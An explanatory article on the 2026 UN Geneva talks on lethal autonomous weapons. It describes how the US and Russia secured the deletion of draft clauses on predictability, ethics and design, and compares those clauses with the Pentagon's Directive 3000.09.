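# Why the United States and Russia both opposed strict rules on autonomous weapons in 2026

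## What was being negotiated in Geneva, and how are decisions made there?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. On 4 September 2026 a CCW expert group adopted a report on what an agreement might contain, after the United States and Russia had insisted on removing several safeguards from the draft. The two are military rivals, and neither government has explained why they took the same side.

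### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) how autonomous weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors take readings such as heat, shape, speed and radar signals. The weapon fires when these readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who switched it on does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated examples. A more elaborate example is the rapid-fire gun that many warships carry to defend against missiles. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without a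 sailor's input.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person still chooses the target. The pilot may sit thousands of kilometres away, but she watches the camera feed, picks out a particular truck and fires at it. Software that only recommends targets is also excluded. A program might search surveillance images and put a building on a list, but an officer then decides whether to attack it. The ICRC excludes such "decision support systems", as well as missiles whose only autonomy is locking on to a target that somebody has already picked.

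These distinctions are less clear in real machines, because one weapon can have several modes. According to a United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, addressed this at its last formal session. He explained that the group's working definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Despite the word "lethal", the group's drafts also covered weapons that only destroy objects.

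### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict with any weapon. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and attack only military targets. They must hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take precautions to limit that harm. The law also bans weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target and weapons that cause needless suffering. All these duties fall on people. A soldier with a rifle can make the assessment when firing, but the ICRC argues that a commander with an autonomous weapon has to make it at activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out over the whole area and period in which it is active. The main legal dispute in Geneva is whether the existing duties are enough for that situation.

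### The treaty and its expert group

The CCW opened for signature in 1981 and has 128 states parties. The main treaty contains general provisions, and separate protocols cover particular weapons and bind only the states that join them. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists five protocols. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons can cite the one on blinding lasers as a precedent, because states agreed to it before armies had made wide use of such lasers.

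The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS. Every party may take part in the group, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. It did not agree on what should follow. Blanchard and Goussac recount that an earlier chair had sorted the proposals into a binding treaty, a non-binding political declaration, and a clarification of existing law, and that governments kept backing different ones.

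In 2023 the parties gave the group a mandate that left that disagreement unresolved. They asked it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements are the parts of such a document, such as a definition, prohibitions and duties. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that rejected one could work on the same text while expecting different results.

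The paragraphs were still hard to agree on, because a government that fears a treaty will read each element as a possible treaty clause, even after repeated reminders that the paper binds nobody. France was still giving that reminder the day before the group finished, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The reluctance went beyond the United States and Russia. Türkiye put on record that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

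The group had 30 days of formal meetings, ten in each year from 2024 to 2026, split into two sessions a year. In den Bosch also held many informal consultations between sessions. He gave the 30-day total when he presented the result to diplomats preparing the CCW's next Review Conference, which is held every five years and would decide what came next. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains the transcript.

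### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch proposed during the second session of 2024 that the group work from a "rolling text", a draft he had put together from states' proposals and would revise as the talks went on. He kept revising it until June 2026, and in July he turned it into a draft final report.

The 18 December 2025 version of the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) shows where the talks stood before their final year. It opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation that had accepted a paragraph in March could still withdraw its acceptance in September. The five parts that follow cover a definition, the law that applies, prohibitions and limits on use, precautions over a weapon's life cycle, and responsibility for what the weapon does.

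Small changes of wording could matter a good deal. The December definition covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair had just restored "identify" and that some observers disliked the change. Each extra verb adds a task that a machine must perform alone before the definition covers it, which gives a government a way to argue that its own weapon falls outside. The chair tried to limit such arguments with a line saying that a system still counts even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

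The text follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, common in arms control, of prohibiting the weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulating the rest. The December prohibitions cover autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. For all other autonomous weapons, the text lists measures that states "should" take. They should limit a weapon's types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of engagements it may carry out on its own. They should also make sure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person's involvement, and that either somebody can deactivate it in time or it disables itself. The list also includes legal reviews, realistic testing and training for operators.

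Blanchard and Goussac note that this structure suits a document that merely describes current law as well as one that creates new rules. The prohibitions in the December text mostly describe current law. A ban on using weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law adds little to that law. The list of practical measures went into more detail than the general rules do, so it gave a government that wanted no new constraints the most to object to.

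Supporters of a treaty thought the text too weak in places. Acheson reports that some observers complained that legal reviews and testing were recommended rather than required. The ICRC objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the July draft didn't ban autonomous weapons that target people. It still judged that draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, and a growing number of governments took the same view of the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from it, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), a report by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

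### Human control and human judgment

Much of the argument was over whether to require human control or human judgment. Most states favour human control, which means that people must be able to direct, limit and stop a weapon's use of force. The United States favours human judgment, which means that people must exercise judgment in deciding to use force but need not control each engagement.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defence radars in a valley. She has a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until its sensors find a target. She studies the valley, checks how the weapon performed in tests, concludes that civilians are unlikely to be near the radars, and launches. She has exercised human judgment over the use of force, quite possibly with care. An hour later, an ambulance stops beside a radar just as the weapon is diving at it, and nobody can call off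 the attack because the weapon is out of radio contact. A standard that requires only human judgment could permit this launch, whereas one that requires human control would also require a fixed area, a time limit, and some means of stopping the attack or making the weapon disarm itself.

Control in this sense does not require a person to approve every shot. The December text limits how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself, so it permits some. A weapon can meet both standards if an operator watches in real time and can intervene, as with the ship's gun, and the ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons in use today have such an operator. The standards lead to different results when a weapon operates far away, for a long time, or where an enemy is jamming the radio link.

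The rolling text combined the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The "and" meant that both would be required, which mattered to those who wanted control. Those who wanted flexibility cared about "context-appropriate", because it left open how much of either a situation required.

### Why one objection is enough

The CCW works by consensus. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), Ebo and Prizeman, who both work in the UN's disarmament office, define consensus as the absence of objection. They explain that it differs from unanimity because a state can dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on record and still let the text pass. Türkiye did roughly that in September 2026, when it said it was ready to join consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations.

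The chair circulates a draft. Delegations go through it paragraph by paragraph and say what they cannot accept, and the chair rewrites it. At the end he asks whether anyone objects. If no one does, he brings down the gavel and the text is adopted. If even one of the 128 parties objects, there is no decision.

If 127 parties would accept a clause and one would not, the 127 cannot outvote the objector. They can soften the clause, drop it, or lose the whole report and with it three years of work. The objector loses much less if it is content with existing law, which stays in place if the talks fail. The majority therefore has the stronger reason to give way, and it faces the same choice over the next clause. The text moves towards what the least willing state will accept, the "lowest common denominator" that Ebo and Prizeman say consensus can produce. The pressure is worst on the last day, when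 no time remains to test whether the objector would really block the report.

Objecting also has drawbacks. A government that blocks a text alone takes all the blame, although Ebo and Prizeman observe that others who share its view can "hide behind" it and stay quiet. Silence is therefore poor evidence of who supports a text. If the CCW produces nothing, frustrated states may take the subject to another forum, so a government that wants to keep it in the CCW has a reason to accept some agreement.

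Countries had used the veto in the CCW before 2026. *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) reports that a few countries prevented progress on autonomous weapons and incendiary weapons at the 2021 Review Conference. Countries can also use the veto on procedural decisions. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia agreed to confirm the rules for that November's annual meeting only if the parties restricted the participation of observers. The parties ended up holding the meeting informally. Human Rights Watch and Varella both advocate stricter rules, but Ebo and Prizeman, writing from inside the UN, describe the same mechanism.

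The consensus rule comes more from habit than from the treaty. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on arms negotiations, pointed out that Article 8 of the CCW, which covers conferences and new protocols, does not contain the word "consensus". The parties have always worked that way, however. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), from the second Review Conference, records that they had proceeded by consensus and never taken a decision by vote. The expert group's mandate, however, explicitly required consensus.

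States that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Ebo and Prizeman trace the separate treaties on landmines and cluster munitions partly to frustration with the CCW. They also describe how North Korea, Iran and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus-based conference in 2013, after which its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. But states that go elsewhere give up the participation of militarily powerful states, which stay in the CCW partly because its decisions require everyone's assent. A treaty made elsewhere does not bind states that don't join it.

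Article 8 of the CCW allows a majority of parties to start negotiations over the objections of others. According to Stop Killer Robots, a state or group of states first sends a written proposal for a protocol, and the UN Secretary-General asks all parties for their views. If a majority agrees, which means at least 65, he convenes a negotiating conference. The 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate from the rolling text would be just enough, if all of them were also willing to proceed despite the others' objections.

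## What did the United States and Russia change in the text in September 2026?

When the expert group began its last session on 31 August 2026, most governments were ready to accept the chair's draft, but the United States and Russia wanted changes. By the time the group finished early on 5 September, it had removed clauses on predictable and explainable weapons, on ethics, and on design and development. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for the removals. The group's report still requires human control and judgment.

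### The week in Geneva

Robert in den Bosch, the chair, circulated the draft on 7 July. On 11 August he sent alternative wordings for many of its paragraphs, and he then held three rounds of informal consultations. When the session opened on 31 August, he told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the United Nations transcript. He skipped the usual general statements. Russia confirmed the rules of procedure on the condition that its agreement would lapse if non-governmental organisations "politicised" the work or accused a state of anything.

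After two days on the definition and human control, the group turned to the rest of the text on Wednesday. The United Nations transcript of that morning is the best public record of what each government wanted. Russia spoke first and asked to delete two paragraphs, one on investigating incidents and one on design and development. The United States commented on more than a dozen paragraphs. Its delegate said that some of them misstated humanitarian law or went beyond the scope of the CCW, and that fixing them was "essential to reaching consensus this week". Any party could block the report, so this was close to a warning of a veto.

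Other governments wanted changes too. Türkiye asked to remove a paragraph saying that states "shall" refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. It argued that the paragraph would affect defence procurement and industrial policy. The chair removed the paragraph in the revised draft he circulated on Thursday morning. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

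Thirteen delegations commented on the revised draft before Russia and the United States did, and none of them rejected it. South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood, and Canada and France could live with it. Switzerland called it the minimum and warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk. Russia welcomed it as "another step in the right direction" but wanted more fine-tuning. The US delegate praised the draft's structure and thought it a good enough basis for further work, which he described as "a technical exercise" in stating the law correctly.

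The group held no formal session on Friday morning, according to the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). That day Reuters published *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), also carried by Defense News, in which three diplomats doubted that there would be an agreement. Le Poidevin reported that a majority supported the draft and that, according to two diplomatic sources, the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. One source feared that time would run out and that provisions discussed for years would be dropped.

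Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States had also formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. She does not name the countries or report a similar Russian effort. One of the diplomats took the US requests as a sign that the United States wanted a consensus. That is plausible, because a government that only wanted the talks to fail could have objected alone.

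The late objections from the United States and Russia were no surprise. On Wednesday the US delegate said that his government had raised its objections repeatedly, Russia described its own as long-standing, and the chair acknowledged that some of the disputed terms had troubled delegations through several drafts. In the last days the two governments pressed their objections harder, when nobody had time left to look for alternatives. By Le Poidevin's account, the US position had by then been hardening for six months.

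The last public session, on Friday, was short. In den Bosch read out how the group understood the definition, and Türkiye put its reservations on record. He then proposed to "stop the clock" and asked the parties to return at 19:30, according to the United Nations transcript. Diplomats stop the clock so that a meeting can run past its deadline while the official date stays the same. That is why the UN dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday.

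Most of what is known about the closed talks comes from a *Washington Post* article of 26 September, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), by the Ukrainian news outlet NV, summarizes its main findings. American and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" for roughly 15 hours. Each country had about ten lawyers there, nearly twice the presence of other delegations, and the changes came so fast that smaller delegations struggled to follow. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the *Post*'s questions.

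A second summary, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) by the Indian news agency IANS, places the 15 hours on the final day and adds that civil society observers had to leave. The period from 19:30 to the early hours of the morning is shorter than 15 hours, so the figure probably includes closed talks earlier on Friday. The chair had planned private consultations from the start of the week, so the closed talks are not evidence of an American or Russian manoeuvre, but they make it hard to establish who proposed which deletion.

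The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement on Saturday. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not public at that point. The first accounts of its contents therefore came from people who had followed the talks.

### What the deleted clauses would have required

The ICRC's August working paper and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, both describe the July draft (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1). In den Bosch explained the 3 September revision (CRP.1/Rev.1) aloud when he presented it. The comparison for the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) comes from Human Rights Watch and the *Washington Post*.

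| Subject | Draft of 7 July | Revision of 3 September | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | The functions that identify, select and engage targets must be adequately predictable and reliable (ICRC) | Still there, with more explanation of the terms | No reference remains (Human Rights Watch) |
| Explainability and traceability | Required in the same paragraph (ICRC) | Still there, with more explanation of the terms | No reference remains (Human Rights Watch) |
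| Ethical considerations | A person must be able to assess them, under a responsible chain of command (Human Rights Watch) | The chair announced no deletion | No reference remains (Human Rights Watch) |
| Human review of targets selected by AI | A person must be able to assess compliance with the law (Human Rights Watch) | The chair announced no deletion | A duty to check such targets before a strike is gone (*Washington Post*, in NV) |
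| Design and development | States should take the elements into account in design, development and use (United Nations) | Still there, with its scope clarified | No reference remains (Human Rights Watch) |
| Which law applies | "Applicable international law, in particular IHL" (Human Rights Watch) | The chair matched the wording to the CCW's preamble | Only humanitarian law (Human Rights Watch) |

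Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest account of why the draft included the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". Under the text, people were to judge in advance whether an attack would be lawful. They can do so only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). States were also to investigate incidents and hold individuals accountable, and Pakistan argued that nobody can do this unless the weapon is traceable and explainable.

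Suppose a loitering munition mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and destroys it. Under the first two requirements, the army would have needed good grounds beforehand to expect such mistakes to be rare. Traceability would have let investigators reconstruct the data and steps that led from a sensor reading to the strike. Explainability would have let an officer learn, in understandable terms, why the system classified the bus as a launcher.

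Russia objected on Wednesday that the terms predictability, traceability and explainability were unclear, and said it did not know how anyone would apply them in practice. It offered to help define them, but said accepting them without definitions would be "problematic". The United States had "serious concerns" about the same clause and proposed that states instead test autonomous weapons "to assess the reliability" of their functions. The chair's wording required the weapons to be reliable, whereas the US text would have required states to find out how reliable they were.

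Several other governments were also uneasy about the clause. The July draft had asked only for "adequate" predictability and reliability, but the chair dropped "adequate" in August because he thought it ambiguous. Türkiye wanted the word back, arguing that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns. Australia and Singapore also asked for a qualifier, according to the United Nations transcript of Wednesday afternoon. The United Kingdom pointed out that the terms have no distinct legal meaning and suggested folding traceability into explainability. The United Arab Emirates doubted that the terms had agreed definitions. But these governments were trying to fix the clause, and Ukraine, which is fighting Russia with drones, said that the existing version reflected "ordinary common sense". A less strict version might well have won broad support.

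Part of the idea survived. According to the United Nations transcript, when in den Bosch presented the report the following week, he said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This resembles the wording the United States had proposed on Wednesday. An army could meet the requirement by studying a weapon and learning that it behaves erratically in fog. The army would then know not to use the weapon in fog, but it would not be obliged to have one that works there.

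**Ethical considerations.** Under the December version of the GGE on LAWS rolling text, states were to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" in the chain of command. This was a modest demand. An officer legally entitled to send autonomous weapons after retreating soldiers, for example, would have had to consider whether a machine should kill them, but she could have decided either way. Human Rights Watch and the *Washington Post* both connect the clause's removal to the United States and Russia, but neither distinguishes the American role from the Russian one.

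According to the *Washington Post*, the US and Russian delegations removed a provision that required people to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. This deletion drew the most attention, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Human Rights Watch does not include such a provision in its list of what the final report lost.

The closest the December text came to requiring human approval of every target was to call for an "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly of the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. A commander could satisfy that at launch by considering what the weapon was likely to hit, without looking at each target as the weapon found it. A weapon that needed approval for every target would not have met the group's definition of an autonomous weapon, so requiring approval would have amounted to a complete ban, whereas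 the draft banned only some of these weapons.

The newspaper's sources were most likely describing the human legal assessment, or part of it, in simpler terms. If so, its loss still matters, because the clause focused on how the machine finds and chooses its targets, and a general requirement of human judgment does not specify what a person has to judge. Alternatively, the July or September drafts may have contained something stronger than the December wording.

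The paragraph asked states to take the agreed elements into account when designing and developing autonomous weapons, as well as when using them. This would have affected engineers, because a weapon that has to stop after an hour or stay inside a valley needs a built-in timer or boundary, which a commander cannot add on the day of the attack.

The evidence is clearest here, because both governments publicly asked on Wednesday to delete the whole paragraph. Russia considered it unnecessary because another paragraph already covered legal reviews during a weapon's development. The United States objected that it didn't make clear what states were supposed to do, and that the phrase "should be taken into account" weakened the legal obligations listed earlier. Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates objected only to some added words about "other possible measures". The duty to review new weapons for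 their legality seems to have survived, since Türkiye was still referring to it on Friday, so the final report does not ignore the period before a weapon's first use.

**International law.** The July draft referred to applicable international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch valued the words "in particular" because they left room for other fields, including human rights law. The difference between the two fields matters most outside war. Humanitarian law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants, whereas human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC warned in August that police and other security services could end up with autonomous weapons built to target people.

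This change is harder to attribute to Washington or Moscow alone. The United States had argued on Wednesday that parts of the text exceeded the CCW's scope, which is consistent with a narrower reference. But the chair had already rewritten the relevant paragraphs on Thursday to match the CCW's preamble, which refers to international law "applicable in armed conflict". He used the same phrase when he described the final report. The narrowing therefore seems to have begun in his compromise draft, a day before the long closed session, although he was responding to objections from delegations.

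Other text may also have been deleted. The paragraph on legal reviews was number 38 in Thursday's draft and number 37 when Türkiye cited it on Friday afternoon, so at least one earlier paragraph had been deleted or merged with another. Austria later complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and blamed "a few delegations" without naming them.

### What stayed in the report

The group kept the definition, with some adjustments. It rejected proposals to define autonomous weapons by their purpose or primary function, which would have let a government argue that the definition didn't cover a weapon designed mainly for something else. The definition distinguishes cases in which people choose the targets from those in which the machine does. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. Officers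 who send a weapon against a column of tanks they have found have chosen the targets, but if they tell it to attack any tank in a valley, the definition covers it because the weapon chooses which tanks to attack.

The final text also kept the requirement of human involvement but changed the word order, from "human judgement and control" in the earlier drafts to "control and human judgment". In the old order, "human" describes both nouns, but in the new one a reader could take "control" to include control by software. Human Rights Watch had asked on 1 September for a text that tied "human" to both. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the original but accepted the new version because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Türkiye put on record that it did not read the phrase as requiring constant, direct human control, which few supporters of human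 control had asked for.

In den Bosch told diplomats that the report also specifies how people exercise control and judgment and lists measures for doing so. The July draft's operational limits and deactivation measure probably survived in some form, since Human Rights Watch does not list them among the losses and Türkiye discussed the clause on mission parameters as part of the text on Friday afternoon. The chair's August wording had already weakened the operational limits before the session by leaving out the number of engagements, as an observer organisation pointed out on Wednesday.

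The report also keeps restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, as well as measures on responsibility and accountability. Whether these provisions or the removed clauses add anything to existing law is a separate dispute.

The most dramatic news coverage came three weeks later, on 28 September, when קאהאן (2026), *ברית מפתיעה* ("a surprising alliance"), retold the *Washington Post* story for the Israeli news site ynet. The article described the deletions as the removal of key clauses meant to ensure human supervision of life-and-death decisions, including an explicit requirement that a person approve targets. It also wrongly called the document a draft treaty. The word "alliance" is too strong as well. The two delegations wanted many of the same deletions and worked on the same text for hours, but each may have been pursuing its own objections.

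The final report still requires human control and judgment, as IANS noted in its summary, although such coverage could easily suggest that the United States and Russia had removed human oversight. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch was more careful, telling the *Washington Post* that the changes "could mean" machines making life-and-death decisions without human control. Commanders need to know how a weapon will behave in order to control it, and the deleted clauses would have obliged states to give them weapons that were predictable in this way.

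### How the participants judged the result

In den Bosch, who had a personal stake in the outcome after three years as chair, called the agreed elements "a monumental result". He acknowledged that each delegation felt it had made difficult concessions. He saw the main achievement as getting governments with very different positions to agree on a substantive text at all.

Austria, which wants a treaty, told the same meeting that the report was "quite below our expectations" and complained about fundamental changes at the last minute. It still called the common ground "no minor feat" and wanted the parties to start negotiating from it. Similarly, Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but considered it a sufficient foundation for treaty talks, in which supporters could try to restore what they had lost.

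In August, the ICRC had said the group had to preserve, among other things, the definition, the prohibitions, the detailed measures for human control, and the requirements for testing and predictability. The definition stayed largely intact. At Türkiye's public request, the chair removed the prohibition on making and transferring unlawful weapons. The final version also omitted the control measures' reference to ethics and the entire predictability requirement. On Thursday, Switzerland had called a fuller draft the minimum, but no government blocked the adoption of the final version.

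Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. By the end of the session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128).

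## What does US policy say about human judgment over the use of force?

The Pentagon has had rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, in an internal policy called Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. It contains requirements on reliability, explainability and design, although the US delegation opposed clauses on all three in Geneva.

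### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive does not define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In practice, the military decides what is appropriate. The service that wants a weapon works out how people will use it, senior Pentagon officials check the plan if the weapon needs their approval, and commanders make the decisions in the field. What counts as appropriate can differ from one weapon to another. A ship's crew has seconds to react to an incoming missile, so their judgment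 may consist mainly of deciding when to switch the gun to automatic mode. Officers planning a strike on a depot may have days to make their decisions.

The rule does not require a person to approve each strike, since the directive sets out how weapons that select their own targets can gain approval. People can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the weapon, area, time and type of target.

The directive requires more than a careful decision to launch. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what the commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators also need clear procedures for switching its functions off. The commander who sends a loitering munition to destroy radars in a valley would need a weapon that stays within limits on time and area, but not necessarily one with a radio link through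 which somebody could call off the attack when an ambulance arrives. The directive classes weapons that an operator can stop in time as "operator-supervised", and the Pentagon can approve weapons outside that category.

Some weapons fall outside the directive altogether, including cyber weapons and mines.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when he presented the 2023 revision that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to the military news site Breaking Defense (2023). Many people, even inside the Pentagon, wrongly believe that the directive bans certain weapons, according to the legal publication Lawfare. It determines which weapons need a senior review on top of the usual procurement procedures.

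A military service must first determine whether its weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but not a whole class of targets. In den Bosch made nearly the same distinction in Geneva, so the Pentagon's vocabulary probably influenced the group's definition.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

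- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by disabling a drone's electronics.

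The ship's anti-missile gun is therefore exempt from the review. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets always needs the review, even if it only guards a base. The directive does not ban such weapons, whereas the ICRC would like an international agreement to ban them.

The military services need approval for all other autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operations. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, must approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of Pentagon lawyers, testers and other officials advises these officials.

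Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design, so a service can do a good deal of research before it needs the first approval.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. But the waiver provision covers only the review and its criteria. The general duties to test weapons, review their legality and design them to allow human judgment appear elsewhere in the directive and would still apply.

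Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review since 2012. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. The military services may have avoided weapons that needed approval, or the Pentagon may have kept its reviews secret.

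The 2023 revision added a flow chart of the decisions and created the working group, but set no major new limits on development, according to a second article by Breaking Defense (2023). Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change".

### What the weapon has to pass

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through "rigorous" hardware and software checks and realistic tests, whether or not it needs senior approval. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must check that later software changes haven't weakened critical safety features.

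The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the services to minimize failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Lawyers must review every planned purchase or modification of an autonomous weapon. They must consider all applicable domestic and international law, "in particular, the law of war", which is the Pentagon's term for international humanitarian law. If a weapon needs senior approval, they complete a preliminary review before formal development and another review before fielding.

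Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition that searches an area for air-defence radars and attacks any it finds, even after jamming cuts the radio link. The weapon is autonomous because nobody picks the particular radar. It needs senior review because it is not a defensive weapon and no operator supervises it.

The Army sends its request to the under secretary for policy. Its engineers show that the munition will disarm itself after 40 minutes, or if it leaves an area the commander has drawn on a map. They also explain how it distinguishes a military radar from the weather radar at a nearby airport, because the officials must check that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The officials look at the test plans and the preliminary legal review and approve development.

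Testers then put out decoys, switch radars on and off, and try to deceive the munition's sensors. In 3 of 200 trials, it dives at the weather radar. The engineers correct the software, the testers repeat the trials, and the Army presents the results for the fielding review. The officials must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also check that operators can understand the controls, that training is adequate, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Once they approve the munition, a commander can launch it without anyone approving the individual radar it attacks.

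Two years later, the Army wants the munition to attack missile trucks as well. The new targets differ substantially from those the officials approved, so the Army needs both approvals again. If it instead builds a version that attacks only a truck the operator has picked on a screen, that version is semi-autonomous and needs neither approval. If a war begins before the fielding review, the vice chairman can request a waiver.

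### How the directive compares with the Geneva clauses

Several of these requirements resemble clauses that the expert group removed in September, as the *Washington Post* also reported. The middle column below comes from the 2023 directive.

| Subject of the Geneva clause | Closest requirement in the directive | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | Sufficient confidence that the weapon functions as anticipated and that failures are rare enough | Pentagon officials decide how much confidence is sufficient |
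| Explainability and traceability | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain | The explanation is for the Pentagon's own personnel |
| Ethical considerations | AI must follow five Pentagon principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable | The principles concern how the Pentagon builds and runs AI; the Geneva clause asked the chain of command to consider ethics |
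| Design and development | The directive applies to both | Little difference in scope |
| Applicable law | Legal reviews cover all applicable law, "in particular" the law of war | The directive is broader than the final Geneva report, which mentions only humanitarian law |
| Human review of targets selected by AI | None for each target of an autonomous weapon | The Geneva clause, as the *Washington Post* described it, would have gone further |

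The match is weakest on human review of targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses"), summarized the *Post*'s comparison and cited checks based on human judgment as an example of the similarity. The directive does require human judgment, but a commander can exercise it without reviewing each target.

In Geneva, the US proposed that states test weapons "to assess the reliability" of their functions. This is close to one of the directive's criteria for fielding a weapon, which requires tests that "assess" its reliability in realistic conditions. The US delegates may therefore have been offering a version of their own rules. But the directive also requires that the tests provide sufficient confidence in the weapon, and this requirement was not in the US proposal.

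The conflict is clearest on design and development. The US delegation had objected that the Geneva paragraph on this subject was unclear about what states should do. The Pentagon gives its own designers many pages of instructions, so the objection could have led to a more precise paragraph instead of a deletion.

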